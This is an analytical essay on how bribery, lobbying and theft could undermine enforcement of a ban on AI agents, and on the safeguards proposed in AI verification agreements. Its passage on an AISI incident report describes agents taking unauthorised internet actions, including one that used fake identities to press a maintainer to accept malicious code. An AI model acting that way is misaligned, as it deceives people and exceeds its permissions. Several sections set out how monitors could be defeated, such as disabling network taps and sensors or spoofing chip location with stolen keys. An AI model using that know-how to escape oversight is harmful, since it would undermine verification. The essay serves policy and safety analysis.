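The servers that prosecutors say reached China in the Supermicro case were worth at least $510 million. For illustration, a bribe of 1% would be $5.1 million, or 34 years' pay for an inspector with an assumed salary of $150,000. Nobody alleges such a payment, but the percentage is realistic, because Iraq paid its oil inspector about 1.2% of the value of the oil.

If the inspector stood to lose ten years' salary, or $1.5 million, refusing the $5.1 million bribe would make financial sense only if his chance of being caught was at least 77%. However, the $510 million is the value of the goods, not the smugglers' profit. If their profit were a tenth of that, or $51 million, the bribe would take a tenth of it.

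Bribery is much harder when more people have to agree to it. If ten inspectors shared the $5.1 million equally, each would receive $510,000, and a 25% chance of being caught would be enough to make refusal worthwhile. Any of the ten could also report the offer.

Recent evidence from wildlife trafficking, another illegal trade, supports the link between profits and bribes. Earth League International's *ELI Corruption Report March 2026* (2026), which describes more than ten years of the group's investigations, found that bribe prices move with commodity prices, changes in the law and pressure from the police. The head of one trafficking network in Bolivia said that bribes to police had risen fivefold from $200 because of stricter enforcement. This is one trafficker's account, but it fits the economic model in which a crackdown raises the price of bribing an officer.

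The three groups of enforcers differ in what they could sell and in who might catch them:

| Enforcers | What a bribe could buy | Who might pay | How many must agree | Who else might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | A warning, a false count of chips or a false certificate | A company or its government | A team leader, or the whole team | Chip makers, power companies, other governments |
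| Cloud staff | A false customer name or an ignored alarm | A company, a criminal group or a foreign state | One or two, unless others read the same records | Billing, security and engineering colleagues |
| Laboratory staff, copying weights | A permanent copy of the model | A foreign state, a rival or a criminal group | Possibly one | Security staff |
| Laboratory staff, hiding a project | Silence | Their own employer | Everyone who knows about it | Former staff, cloud providers |

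### Inspectors and the chips they would count

Inspectors would have an easier job than prohibition agents had in one respect, because very few companies can make an advanced AI chip, while anyone with sugar, yeast and a still could make alcohol. The MIRI team points out that American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of these chips, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them in a couple of plants. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies dominate the supply of the specialized memory the chips use. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so anyone evading the ban would have to keep getting new ones.

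A bribed inspector who reported 5,000 chips at a site that had bought 8,000 would contradict the maker's sales records. Garoupa and Klerman expect bribery to be futile in this situation, because more than one person has the evidence. Checking reports against sales records works only if somebody tracks the chips after their first sale, which exporters have found difficult.

Large data centres are also hard to hide, and people who live near them often object to them. In November 2026, American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Those voters were objecting to lawful projects, but a smuggler who had bribed the inspector of an illegal data centre would still have faced opposition from its neighbours.

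An inspector of AI agents would have to judge what the chips were doing, which neighbours and power companies cannot see. A second inspector could recount the chips a month later, but he might have trouble establishing whether a system had acted without approval months earlier. If the first inspector had classified that system as a chat service, it might have been an honest mistake. A bribe would then be as hard to prove as Oliveira's was before the Iraqi documents came out.

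The number of people to bribe depends on how the inspectors work. A draft treaty on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let one country demand an inspection in another. Article X would require both the inspected country and the requesting country to approve the inspectors. The inspected government could not choose friendly inspectors on its own, but it might reject the strictest candidates until the list suited it. Article IX would also place auditors inside some high-risk organisations. These auditors would know the work much better than a visiting inspector, but the staff would have years to learn whether any of them had debts that might make them easier to bribe.

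Progress in AI could remove some of the advantage of controlling chips. The MIRI team expects research on hardware and algorithms to reduce the number of chips needed for dangerous work. If the number halved every year, a project that needs 32,000 chips today would need 1,000 in five years, and far more buildings could hold them. Running a finished agent already takes far fewer chips than training the model behind it. The inspectorate would have to hire more people and supervise each of them less, and an evader could look for the site whose inspector was most willing to take a bribe. However, the team thinks a rogue state with few chips would need many years to overcome a coalition's advantage. The team's argument is about detecting forbidden projects, and the consequences for bribery are inferred from it.

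### Cloud providers and lawful services

Under an agent ban, cloud companies would have to know who their customers were and roughly what they were doing. The AT&T and Coinbase cases suggest that the employees who check this could be cheap to bribe.

Lawful AI services would help hide banned agents, as permits for industrial alcohol helped hide bootlegging in the 1920s. The amount of computing used would probably be weaker evidence of a violation than hair oil deliveries were in Philadelphia, because a popular chat service and a smaller number of busy agents might use similar amounts.

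A customer who bribed one clerk might still be caught. Computers record their own use, and billing, security and engineering staff may all be able to read part of the record. If any of them could report him, he would have to bribe them all or hope that nobody looked. Unlike a glimpse of a truck at a ferry dock, the records can also outlast the offence if nobody deletes them.

The cloud company itself might prefer not to know whether a customer is running banned agents. If the customer pays it $50 million a year, an employee who reports him may be unpopular with the sales department. American export controls already have this problem. Alvarez & Marsal (2026), a consultancy, quotes David Peters, the official in charge of enforcing them, as saying that companies too often treat penalties "as a mere cost of doing business". The maximum civil penalty is about $374,000 per violation, and Peters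 has asked Congress to raise it. Prosecutors can charge many violations at once and can also bring criminal cases. But if a ban on agents relied on occasional fines of that size, a cloud company could ignore a valuable customer's agents without being bribed.

### Laboratory staff and model weights

To keep a forbidden project secret, an AI company would need everyone who worked on it, possibly dozens of engineers, to keep quiet. It would probably not have to bribe them, because AI companies commonly pay their staff partly in shares, which would already give many of them a reason to stay silent. Suppose an engineer holds shares worth $3 million and expects a scandal to cut their value by 40%. She would expect reporting the project to cost her $1.2 million. High pay is supposed to deter dishonesty by giving people more to lose, but here it would discourage engineers from reporting the project.

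Stealing the weights requires far fewer people. Suppose that 200 employees can copy them and each has a 0.5% chance of selling a copy in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one sells a copy that year is 63%. If only 20 employees have access, the chance is below 10%. The figures are invented, but the example shows that a company can have very honest staff and still be likely to lose its weights.

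A thief who takes model weights needs to succeed only once, because nobody can reliably recall a file after others have copied it. A smuggler who bribed a customs inspector in 1925 still had to get the next truck across, and an honest officer might stop that one. The buyer of stolen weights would need chips to run the model, so controls on chips would limit the damage. But a ban that slowed the development of new models would also keep the stolen one from becoming outdated, which would make it worth more to a thief.

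A foreign government is perhaps the most worrying buyer, because it can pay more than a company and offer protection afterwards. Lohn argues that China has more reason to steal American AI now that the best models give an advantage in cyber operations. Anthropic has restricted access to its Mythos model, so China might have to steal it to learn what it can do. Lohn also says Beijing has used both rewards and coercion to bring AI researchers to China. But he calls its incentives mixed, because it distrusts foreign technology and Chinese companies do well with their own cheap models.

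A government with good hackers may not need to bribe anyone. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. The study concluded that AI laboratories could not protect their model weights from the most capable states. A former OpenAI researcher told Gladstone about two weaknesses, one of which OpenAI had left open for months after someone raised it internally. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated, and researchers told Gladstone that security had improved somewhat. Lohn also reports that Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic have accused China of using their models' answers to train copies. If such methods work well enough, evaders do not need an enforcer's help, which weakens the argument about bribery but does not make the ban easier to enforce.

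Fear of the technology might make some employees refuse any sum. Few customs inspectors can have believed that a truckload of whisky would kill their children, but some people in AI believe something like that about superintelligence. In the economic models, this would count as a very high dishonesty cost. Such fear would probably protect a ban best against the most extreme projects. An employee who would never help to build a superintelligence might see little harm in ignoring an agent that does a company's accounts. The people who are most afraid may also avoid working for AI companies. Former insiders told Gladstone that many laboratories had poor controls because their culture favoured speed over security, which does not suggest that fear governed their daily work.

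### Governments that evade the ban themselves

A government that had signed the ban might order its own officials to help evade it. Officials who obeyed would keep their salaries and might be promoted, while those who refused could lose their jobs or worse. Higher pay would only give them more to lose by refusing. Arce Gómez's police in Bolivia were in this position after the traffickers' allies took over the government.

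The MIRI team warns that a coalition member could secretly move research to a country outside the coalition, and that a state which thought it could build superintelligence before anyone stopped it might try. An international inspector would not take orders from that state, but he would depend on it for visas, transport and access. The state could also offer him money, as Iraq did to Oliveira and, by his own account, to Ekéus.

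*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, argues that governments that understood the danger would not want to cheat. If leaders expected superintelligence to kill them and their families, they would sincerely help enforce the treaty and be willing to use force against a state that broke it. The page notes that North Korea's leaders defied the world to get nuclear weapons but have not used them.

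This argument depends on what leaders believe. The page concedes that a state might be reckless enough to go ahead if it thought AI had a 95% chance of bringing great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. A ban on agents would also cover ordinary systems that write software or process tax returns. Even leaders who fear superintelligence could think it safe to run these secretly while their rivals did without them. Fear might therefore keep states in a treaty on superintelligence, but it would give them less reason to obey a broader ban.

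A state that cheats on the ban would also find it hard to hide this from other states. Foreign intelligence services can watch its data centres and listen to its officials without depending on an inspector's report. But they may be slow to share what they know, and a government that needs the cheating state's cooperation on something else may say nothing.

### Lobbying, campaign money and jobs

AI companies could legally weaken a ban, without bribing any enforcer, by persuading legislators to define agents narrowly, grant exemptions or keep the inspectorate small. Honest inspectors would then enforce only the weakened ban. The MIRI team expects companies to lobby against joining its proposed coalition if competitors abroad can undercut them.

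AI companies already spend heavily on lobbying. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Six companies, including Alphabet, Nvidia and OpenAI, employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, which Fortune (2026) calculated was more than one for every two members of Congress. Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI then each spent a record quarterly amount on lobbying between July and September. According to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), their filings add up to $5.79 million, while a watchdog group put the total at about $7.5 million. The filings are hard to compare because Nvidia used a different accounting method from the other two.

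These sums are small beside the decisions at stake. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* cites an estimate that export controls had cost Nvidia $50 billion in sales to China. The company raised its yearly lobbying budget from $640,000 to $4.9 million (Infobae gives $6 million for 2025). The $4.9 million is about a hundredth of 1% of those lost sales. The government loosened the controls in late 2025. Nvidia's lobbying may have helped, but the timing does not prove it. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that lobbying figures in general do not show that a company won a favour, or even which side of a proposal it took.

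Election spending has been larger, and it is easier to assess because election results are public. Two networks of campaign groups spent money on the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation. Public First wants stricter oversight. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that Public First, by its own count, spent more than $63 million. A tracker cited by Stan puts their combined spending lower, at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress.

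The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost the primary in June, which may have pleased a company that hoped to frighten other legislators, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

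At least 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. This is weak evidence that its money won races, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. In late October, Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance experts told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate, but she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

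Money spent in a safe seat may still buy goodwill from someone who will be in Congress for years. In Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center predicted that the spending would "absolutely" pay off once the new Congress took office. His prediction can't be tested until Congress has voted on some AI laws.

Part of the AI industry has done something close to financing a campaign for stricter enforcement, which bootleggers did not do, at least not openly. Scripps News reports that Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million raised by Public First's main group, although Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. This split makes the industry less likely to capture Congress as a bloc, but Anthropic sells agents and would not necessarily support a ban on them.

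Jobs can influence officials too. A body that inspected AI systems would need people with rare technical skills and would compete for them with the companies it inspected. Suppose an inspector earns $150,000 and hopes to earn $400,000 at one of those companies later. Over five years, he would earn $1.25 million more there than by staying. This gives him a reason to avoid making enemies at those companies, even if none of them makes him an offer while he is still an inspector.

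There is little evidence that this already happens in AI policy. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* mentions that OpenAI hired another former adviser to President Trump to lead its global energy policy. As for moves from industry into government, Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, quotes a critic who called Trump's technology adviser, David Sacks, "a representative of Big Tech". A hiring announcement and a critic's opinion do not show that either man did anyone a favour. A comparison of officials' decisions before and after they changed jobs would be better evidence.

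### Whether agents could pay or persuade enforcers

Unlike whisky, an AI agent can write to people, answer their objections and keep trying, so the banned product might itself help corrupt the people who enforce the ban.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in August 2026 that an agent had tried something similar. AISI's *Incident Report* covers a cybersecurity exercise that its staff ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the open internet, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. The code needed approval from a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts. The agent created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to agree, but the maintainer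 refused.

A maintainer is in some ways like an inspector, since other people rely on the approval of both. But the agent tried to deceive the maintainer, and AISI does not report that it offered money. The conditions were also unusual, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour. In some runs a faulty prompt implied that no permitted solution existed, though agents also broke the limits in runs where the instructions were sound. AISI could not tell whether the agent understood that the people were real. Its report shows that an agent can put pressure on a human reviewer without being instructed to, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use or that a bribe would be the next step.

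Experiments on persuasion involved many more people and much lower stakes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 written conversations. On political questions, AI moved people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them. In another test, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for a conversation with a professional fundraiser.

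The advantage seems to come from volume. AI made many more factual claims in each conversation, and when the researchers restricted it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The total number of claims predicted its success better than the number of accurate claims did. An inspector who has to decide quickly after a long written exchange with an AI system could be vulnerable to this. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that AI persuading human auditors is a possible danger, but they did not test it.

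Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, and the effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. The fading would not help if the inspector had already signed a false certificate. However, participants had to give up only part of a £1 bonus, while an inspector who signs a false certificate could lose his career and his freedom. None of the participants had a duty to refuse, a colleague to consult or a supervisor who might check the decision.

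Neither study shows an agent paying anyone. To bribe an enforcer, an agent would need control of money, and the enforcer would have to trust that the payment was real and would stay secret. A company that gave an agent both the money and the task would be bribing the enforcer through the agent. An agent that offered a bribe on its own initiative would be something new, and it would be unclear whom to prosecute for the offer. The enforcer who accepted would more clearly be an offender, since the law on taking bribes does not usually depend on who or what made the offer.

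## How proposed AI agreements could guard against bribed enforcers

Researchers who design ways to verify AI agreements mostly want to catch governments that cheat, and they focus less on inspectors who take bribes. Many of their safeguards would still make bribery harder, because a company with a forbidden project needs someone to ignore it, just as a government does.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is a full treaty text in fifteen articles. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so a small owner could not easily train a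 forbidden model. People could keep using existing models, so most of today's agents would remain legal.

The agreement's fifteen articles contain no clause on bribery. They do not set inspectors' pay, require inspectors to rotate or fix a penalty for a false report, although the agreement's technical body could add such rules later. Scher and colleagues mention, as a precedent for protecting secrets, that staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, face criminal penalties for leaks. Penalties for leaks would not cover an inspector who takes a bribe to stay silent about a violation.

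### Inspectors from rival countries

Under the draft, a company planning a run between the two limits would have to show its code and data to the technical body. Two on-site inspectors, one American and one Chinese, would then have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes.

A company that bribed the American inspector would still have to deal with the Chinese one. If each had a 20% chance of reporting an offer, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would report it would be 36%. The inspectors also answer to different governments. An American company with political influence in Washington might get an uncooperative American inspector transferred, as Dwyer allegedly offered to do for a Coast Guard man, but it could hardly do the same to a Chinese official. China would also have reasons to reward an inspector who caught an American company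 cheating.

Requiring two signatures prevents false approvals better than it prevents extortion. Since either inspector can stop a run, either can demand money to let it go ahead. If a month's delay would cost a company $5 million, an inspector could ask for a large sum to sign on time. A competitor could also pay an inspector to keep finding faults. A corrupt refusal would be hard to prove because inspectors are supposed to be strict, but a quick review by other experts would make such a refusal harder to sustain.

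Collusion between the two governments is a more serious danger. At first, the United States and China would be the only members of the council that runs the agreement. The council can appoint and recall the head of the technical body, and each member can veto the body's decisions. If both governments wanted to protect their favourite companies, they could tell their inspectors to approve the work. Other countries could ask for an inspection of a suspected site, but the council would have to agree unanimously.

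The same rule would let either government block an inspection of its own territory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that inspectors could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as happens with nuclear agreements. This would put some pressure on a government that used its veto, but other countries would still not know what was at the site. Adding members to the council would make collusion harder, but if decisions still had to be unanimous, it would also give an evader more governments to seek a veto from.

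A bribed official could also warn a company about an inspection. The draft gives the inspected country 24 hours to open the site, but officials could watch the site and search departing vehicles during that time, which makes a warning less useful. But if a government first uses the agreement's dispute procedure, it has to tell the accused country about its concern and allow five days for an explanation. Someone could delete records or move a few racks of chips in that time, though nobody could empty a large data centre.

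### Rotation and random assignment

Random assignment prevents a company from choosing a lenient inspector, and it was part of the package that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more truthful. Rotation gives inspectors and companies less time to get to know each other. A company would have to offer a bribe to a near stranger, who might report it, and then offer another to the next inspector.

Rotating inspectors works better against bribes to hide a long-running project than against bribes to help with a theft. Suppose one inspector in ten is corrupt. With permanent postings, a data centre has a 10% chance of getting a corrupt inspector, who could protect a forbidden project there for years. If the inspectorate instead draws a new name every month, honest inspectors will make most of the visits, and at least one is very likely to visit during a project that lasts all year. But there is a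 72% chance that a corrupt inspector will visit at least once during the year, and one visit could be enough to help someone steal the model weights. The draft forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices away, so guards would have to search inspectors as they left.

Random assignment also needs a large pool of inspectors, and the draft's rule that both countries must approve a special inspection team could leave only a few to choose from. A company could then try to befriend all of them in advance. The official who draws the names would be worth bribing too, unless both governments watched the draw.

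Frequent moves also give inspectors less time to learn how each data centre works. American nuclear regulators avoid this problem by keeping two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, much like the draft's embedded auditors. It might work best to combine a resident who knows the site with a randomly chosen visitor who repeats some of the resident's checks.

### Six overlapping layers

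Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for AI work that uses thousands of chips over several months. Each layer, if fully developed, should be able to detect a violation without the others. An offender would have to bribe different people to defeat each one:

| Layer | What it could reveal | Whom an offender might bribe |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The code and data a chip has used | Chip designers, or people with access to the chips' secret keys |
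| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Technicians who install or repair the taps |
| Sensors for power and heat | Roughly how much work the chips have done | Technicians, or staff who analyse the readings |
| Whistleblower programmes | Whatever employees decide to report | Employees, or the official who receives their reports |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Employees or interviewers |
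| National intelligence | Hidden sites and private messages | Intelligence officers |

If each layer independently had a 50% chance of detecting a forbidden project, all six together would have a 98% chance. A bribed technician who disabled both the taps and the sensors would reduce this only to 94%, provided that the other four layers could all detect the same project.

That condition may not hold. Baker and colleagues point out that an offender will choose the kind of violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. Sensors in declared data centres would not detect a secret one elsewhere. If only whistleblowers were likely to expose the secret site, the chance of detection would be 50%, however many sensors the inspectors had installed at declared sites.

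There are fewer safeguards against bribed inspectors at small sites. Scher and colleagues rate satellite images and checks on electricity use as very useful for finding a site with the power of 10,000 H100s, but not for one with the power of 100. To find the smaller site, other countries would depend mainly on declarations, sales records, visits, whistleblowers and surveillance of the black market. An inspector's false report would be more valuable there because less evidence would contradict it.

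The draft also suggests that police could pose as buyers or sellers of chips to catch smugglers. Governments could use similar stings to test their own inspectors, as the prohibition agents did with Scriber. An inspector who knows that some bribe offers are fake has a good reason to report them all.

### Monitoring equipment that shows tampering

Monitoring equipment is most useful against a bribed inspector if it leaves a record that someone else can check later. Tamper-evident equipment shows signs of damage if anyone opens or alters it. The IAEA already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. An inspector could take a bribe to ignore a broken seal on a rack of AI chips, but the next inspector might find it.

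Baker and colleagues also propose keeping accounts of chip use. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which can do 7.2 million chip-hours of work in a 30-day month. The company declares what it ran, and sensors on the power supply show roughly how busy the chips were. Inspectors repeat randomly chosen parts of the declared work on chips they trust and check whether the results match. If the sensors indicate 7 million chip-hours and the declared work accounts for only 6 million, the company has to explain the rest. An inspector bribed to approve a false declaration could not easily make these figures agree.

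The method is less precise than ordinary bookkeeping. With a 5% margin of error, the company in this example could run 500 chips on undeclared work all month. That might be too few to train a leading model but enough to run many agents. Baker and colleagues think that network taps and security features inside the chips might work for smaller projects because they would show the code and data, whereas power sensors show only the amount of work.

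Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, see promise in limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside the group. The slow connection could carry the text of a chatbot's answers but not the much larger amount of data needed to train a model across many groups. Two inspectors could examine the same cables on different days, so a false report by one would be easy to expose. But the limit would do little to enforce an agent ban, since people could still run agents on models that have already been trained.

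Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the methods they review to need years of research, and they suggest that physical access to data centres can often replace the missing technology. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend heavily on human inspectors, making protection against bribery more urgent.

### Shared suppliers and bribed technicians

Rival governments could both be deceived if they relied on the same supplier. A weakness in the security features of Nvidia's chips, for example, could affect data centres in both countries. An American and a Chinese inspector might then confirm the same false record in good faith.

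A company could try to bribe a chip designer to create such a weakness. A hardware expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed said this would be difficult to keep quiet, because changing an existing design normally requires several people's approval and leaves a paper trail. Paying for knowledge of an existing flaw might be cheaper. Baker and colleagues found that companies that reward people for reporting hardware flaws rarely offer more than $100,000, even for critical ones. A company making $500 million a year from evading a ban could easily offer more.

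Secret keys are another weak point. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that could prove their location by answering signals from servers around the world, since a distant chip takes longer to reply. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret key. Anyone who obtained the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, so one bribe to someone with access to many keys could do more damage than bribes to several inspectors.

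Baker and colleagues would reduce the dependence on chip makers by using separate monitoring devices with simple, published designs. Both governments would examine the designs and take apart a random sample of the finished devices to check for hidden changes. This should make a corrupt supplier easier to catch, but precise monitoring might need a device for every chip, which would mean millions of devices and people to install and repair them.

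A technician could take a bribe to fit a sensor badly, and the result would look like an ordinary fault. Under the draft agreement, the operator must switch off the chips if monitoring cannot provide enough assurance about what they are doing, so such a fault would not help a company hide its work.

The rule also lets the technician threaten an innocent company. If each of the 10,000 chips in the earlier example earned $3 an hour, a day's shutdown would cost the owner $720,000. The owner might pay a technician not to report an invented fault. Sending a second technician from the rival country would help with both problems, though at considerable cost.

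Baker and colleagues mention bribery as a risk in the secure computing centres where inspectors would analyse a company's confidential data. The inspected side would guard the exits, and someone might bribe the guards to let secrets out. They point out that companies already accept this risk in their own data centres. This is a reasonable answer about secrets, which the company wants to protect, but it is less reassuring about false results, because the company itself might pay for them.

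### Interviews, asylum and rewards for whistleblowers

Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in OpenAI's paper on its GPT-4 model, 85 of whom OpenAI called core contributors. If each of those 85 people had a 2% chance of reporting a forbidden project, there would be an 82% chance that at least one did. But a company could greatly reduce the risk of being reported by choosing a smaller team of people it trusted. Baker and colleagues also warn that projects may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work.

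Interviews make it harder to buy an employee's silence, because he would have to lie when asked directly, and his lies would have to match his colleagues'. Under the draft agreement, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects or were working on related ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so officials could probably interview a large share of them.

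The draft also lets the researcher's own government supervise the interview to prevent misconduct. This could protect him from a bullying foreign official, but an engineer on a secret government project would be answering in front of the government that ordered it. Baker and colleagues are unsure how well interviews would work, since some employees lie convincingly. More reliable lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

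The draft would protect employees who want to report a violation by forbidding retaliation and canceling any secrecy agreement that prevented them from reporting. It would also offer them and their families asylum. This is especially important when the offender is a government, because a reward is of little use to an employee who fears being imprisoned for reporting.

It would not replace the money an employee loses by speaking up. The engineer in the earlier example would have lost $1.2 million on her shares, so she might need a reward of at least that much. Baker and colleagues suggest financial rewards. Scher and colleagues treat them as a possible addition to the draft, but warn that governments might see them as paying citizens to betray their country.

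Large rewards would also tempt people to make false reports. Seventeen H100s, one more than the draft's limit for unmonitored chips, cost about $530,000. If the reward were $1 million, someone could in theory profit by hiding the chips in a competitor's building and reporting them. An employee could frame their own company for less by starting a forbidden training run on its machines. Investigators would need to establish who bought the chips or started the run before paying a reward.

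False reports could also help a guilty company. The draft allows at most 20 special inspections per country each year, unless the council changes the limit. A company with a secret data centre could try to use up some of these by having people send believable reports about innocent sites. The council would have to find the reports credible before approving an inspection, which should stop the clumsier attempts.

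The draft also contains conflicting rules about whistleblowers' names. One allows the technical body to reveal an informant's identity only when strictly necessary. Another requires it to give the American and Chinese governments all the information it receives. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret Chinese project, the technical body could therefore pass his report to Beijing. He might be safer going directly to the American government, which the draft also permits. The final text would need to exempt informants' names from the sharing rule, but an official who knew a name could still sell it.

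### Audits that companies arrange themselves

No government has adopted these plans, but some American AI companies will soon have to hire outside auditors. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the first law in the country to require yearly independent audits of AI developers' safety practices, starting in 2028 (Hunton, *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, 2026). The law regulates these companies but does not ban agents.

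The audits apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. This training threshold is a hundred times the level at which the draft agreement would ban training. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026), only a handful of models exceed the 10²⁶ threshold now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

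Each company has to retain its own auditor, so it chooses the firm that will judge it. It presumably also pays that firm and can choose not to rehire it. The polluting factories in Gujarat had much the same power over their auditors before the experiment. With so few companies covered at first, an auditor that lost one might struggle to find another client of that size.

The auditor will check whether the company follows a safety framework that the company wrote. An honest auditor could therefore approve a company with a weak framework, as long as the company followed it. During the debate on the bill, the industry group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. TechNet was worried about the burden on companies, but vague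 standards would also protect a corrupt auditor, who could defend a false approval as a difference of opinion.

State officials will be able to check some of the auditors' work. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) reports that the state's emergency management agency and attorney general will receive the full audits, while the public will see redacted summaries. Hunton's account suggests that officials will also receive redacted summaries. The difference matters because officials would need the auditors' evidence, not just their conclusions, to tell whether they had done the work.

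The law also requires large developers to set up anonymous internal channels for employees to report problems. An employee who suspected managers of bribing the auditor would therefore be reporting it to the same company. The attorney general can seek civil penalties, which CBS News put at up to $3 million per violation shortly before the bill became law. For a company that only just met the revenue threshold, the maximum would be 0.6% of a year's revenue.

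OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. They may well want stricter safety rules, but being able to choose their own auditors also makes their support easier to understand. Illinois could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

A public register of auditors, like the one in California's bill AB 1405, could give auditors more to lose. A firm that could be struck off for one false report would risk its income from every client, not just the one that paid for the lie. But a register alone would not stop a company from choosing the most lenient firm on it.

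The White House accord of September 2026 and the pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI to host embedded evaluators are all voluntary. A company that can end the arrangement has some power over its evaluators even if someone else pays them. Evaluators would be more independent if they had fixed terms, were paid from a fund the company doesn't control, and could be dismissed only by an outside body.
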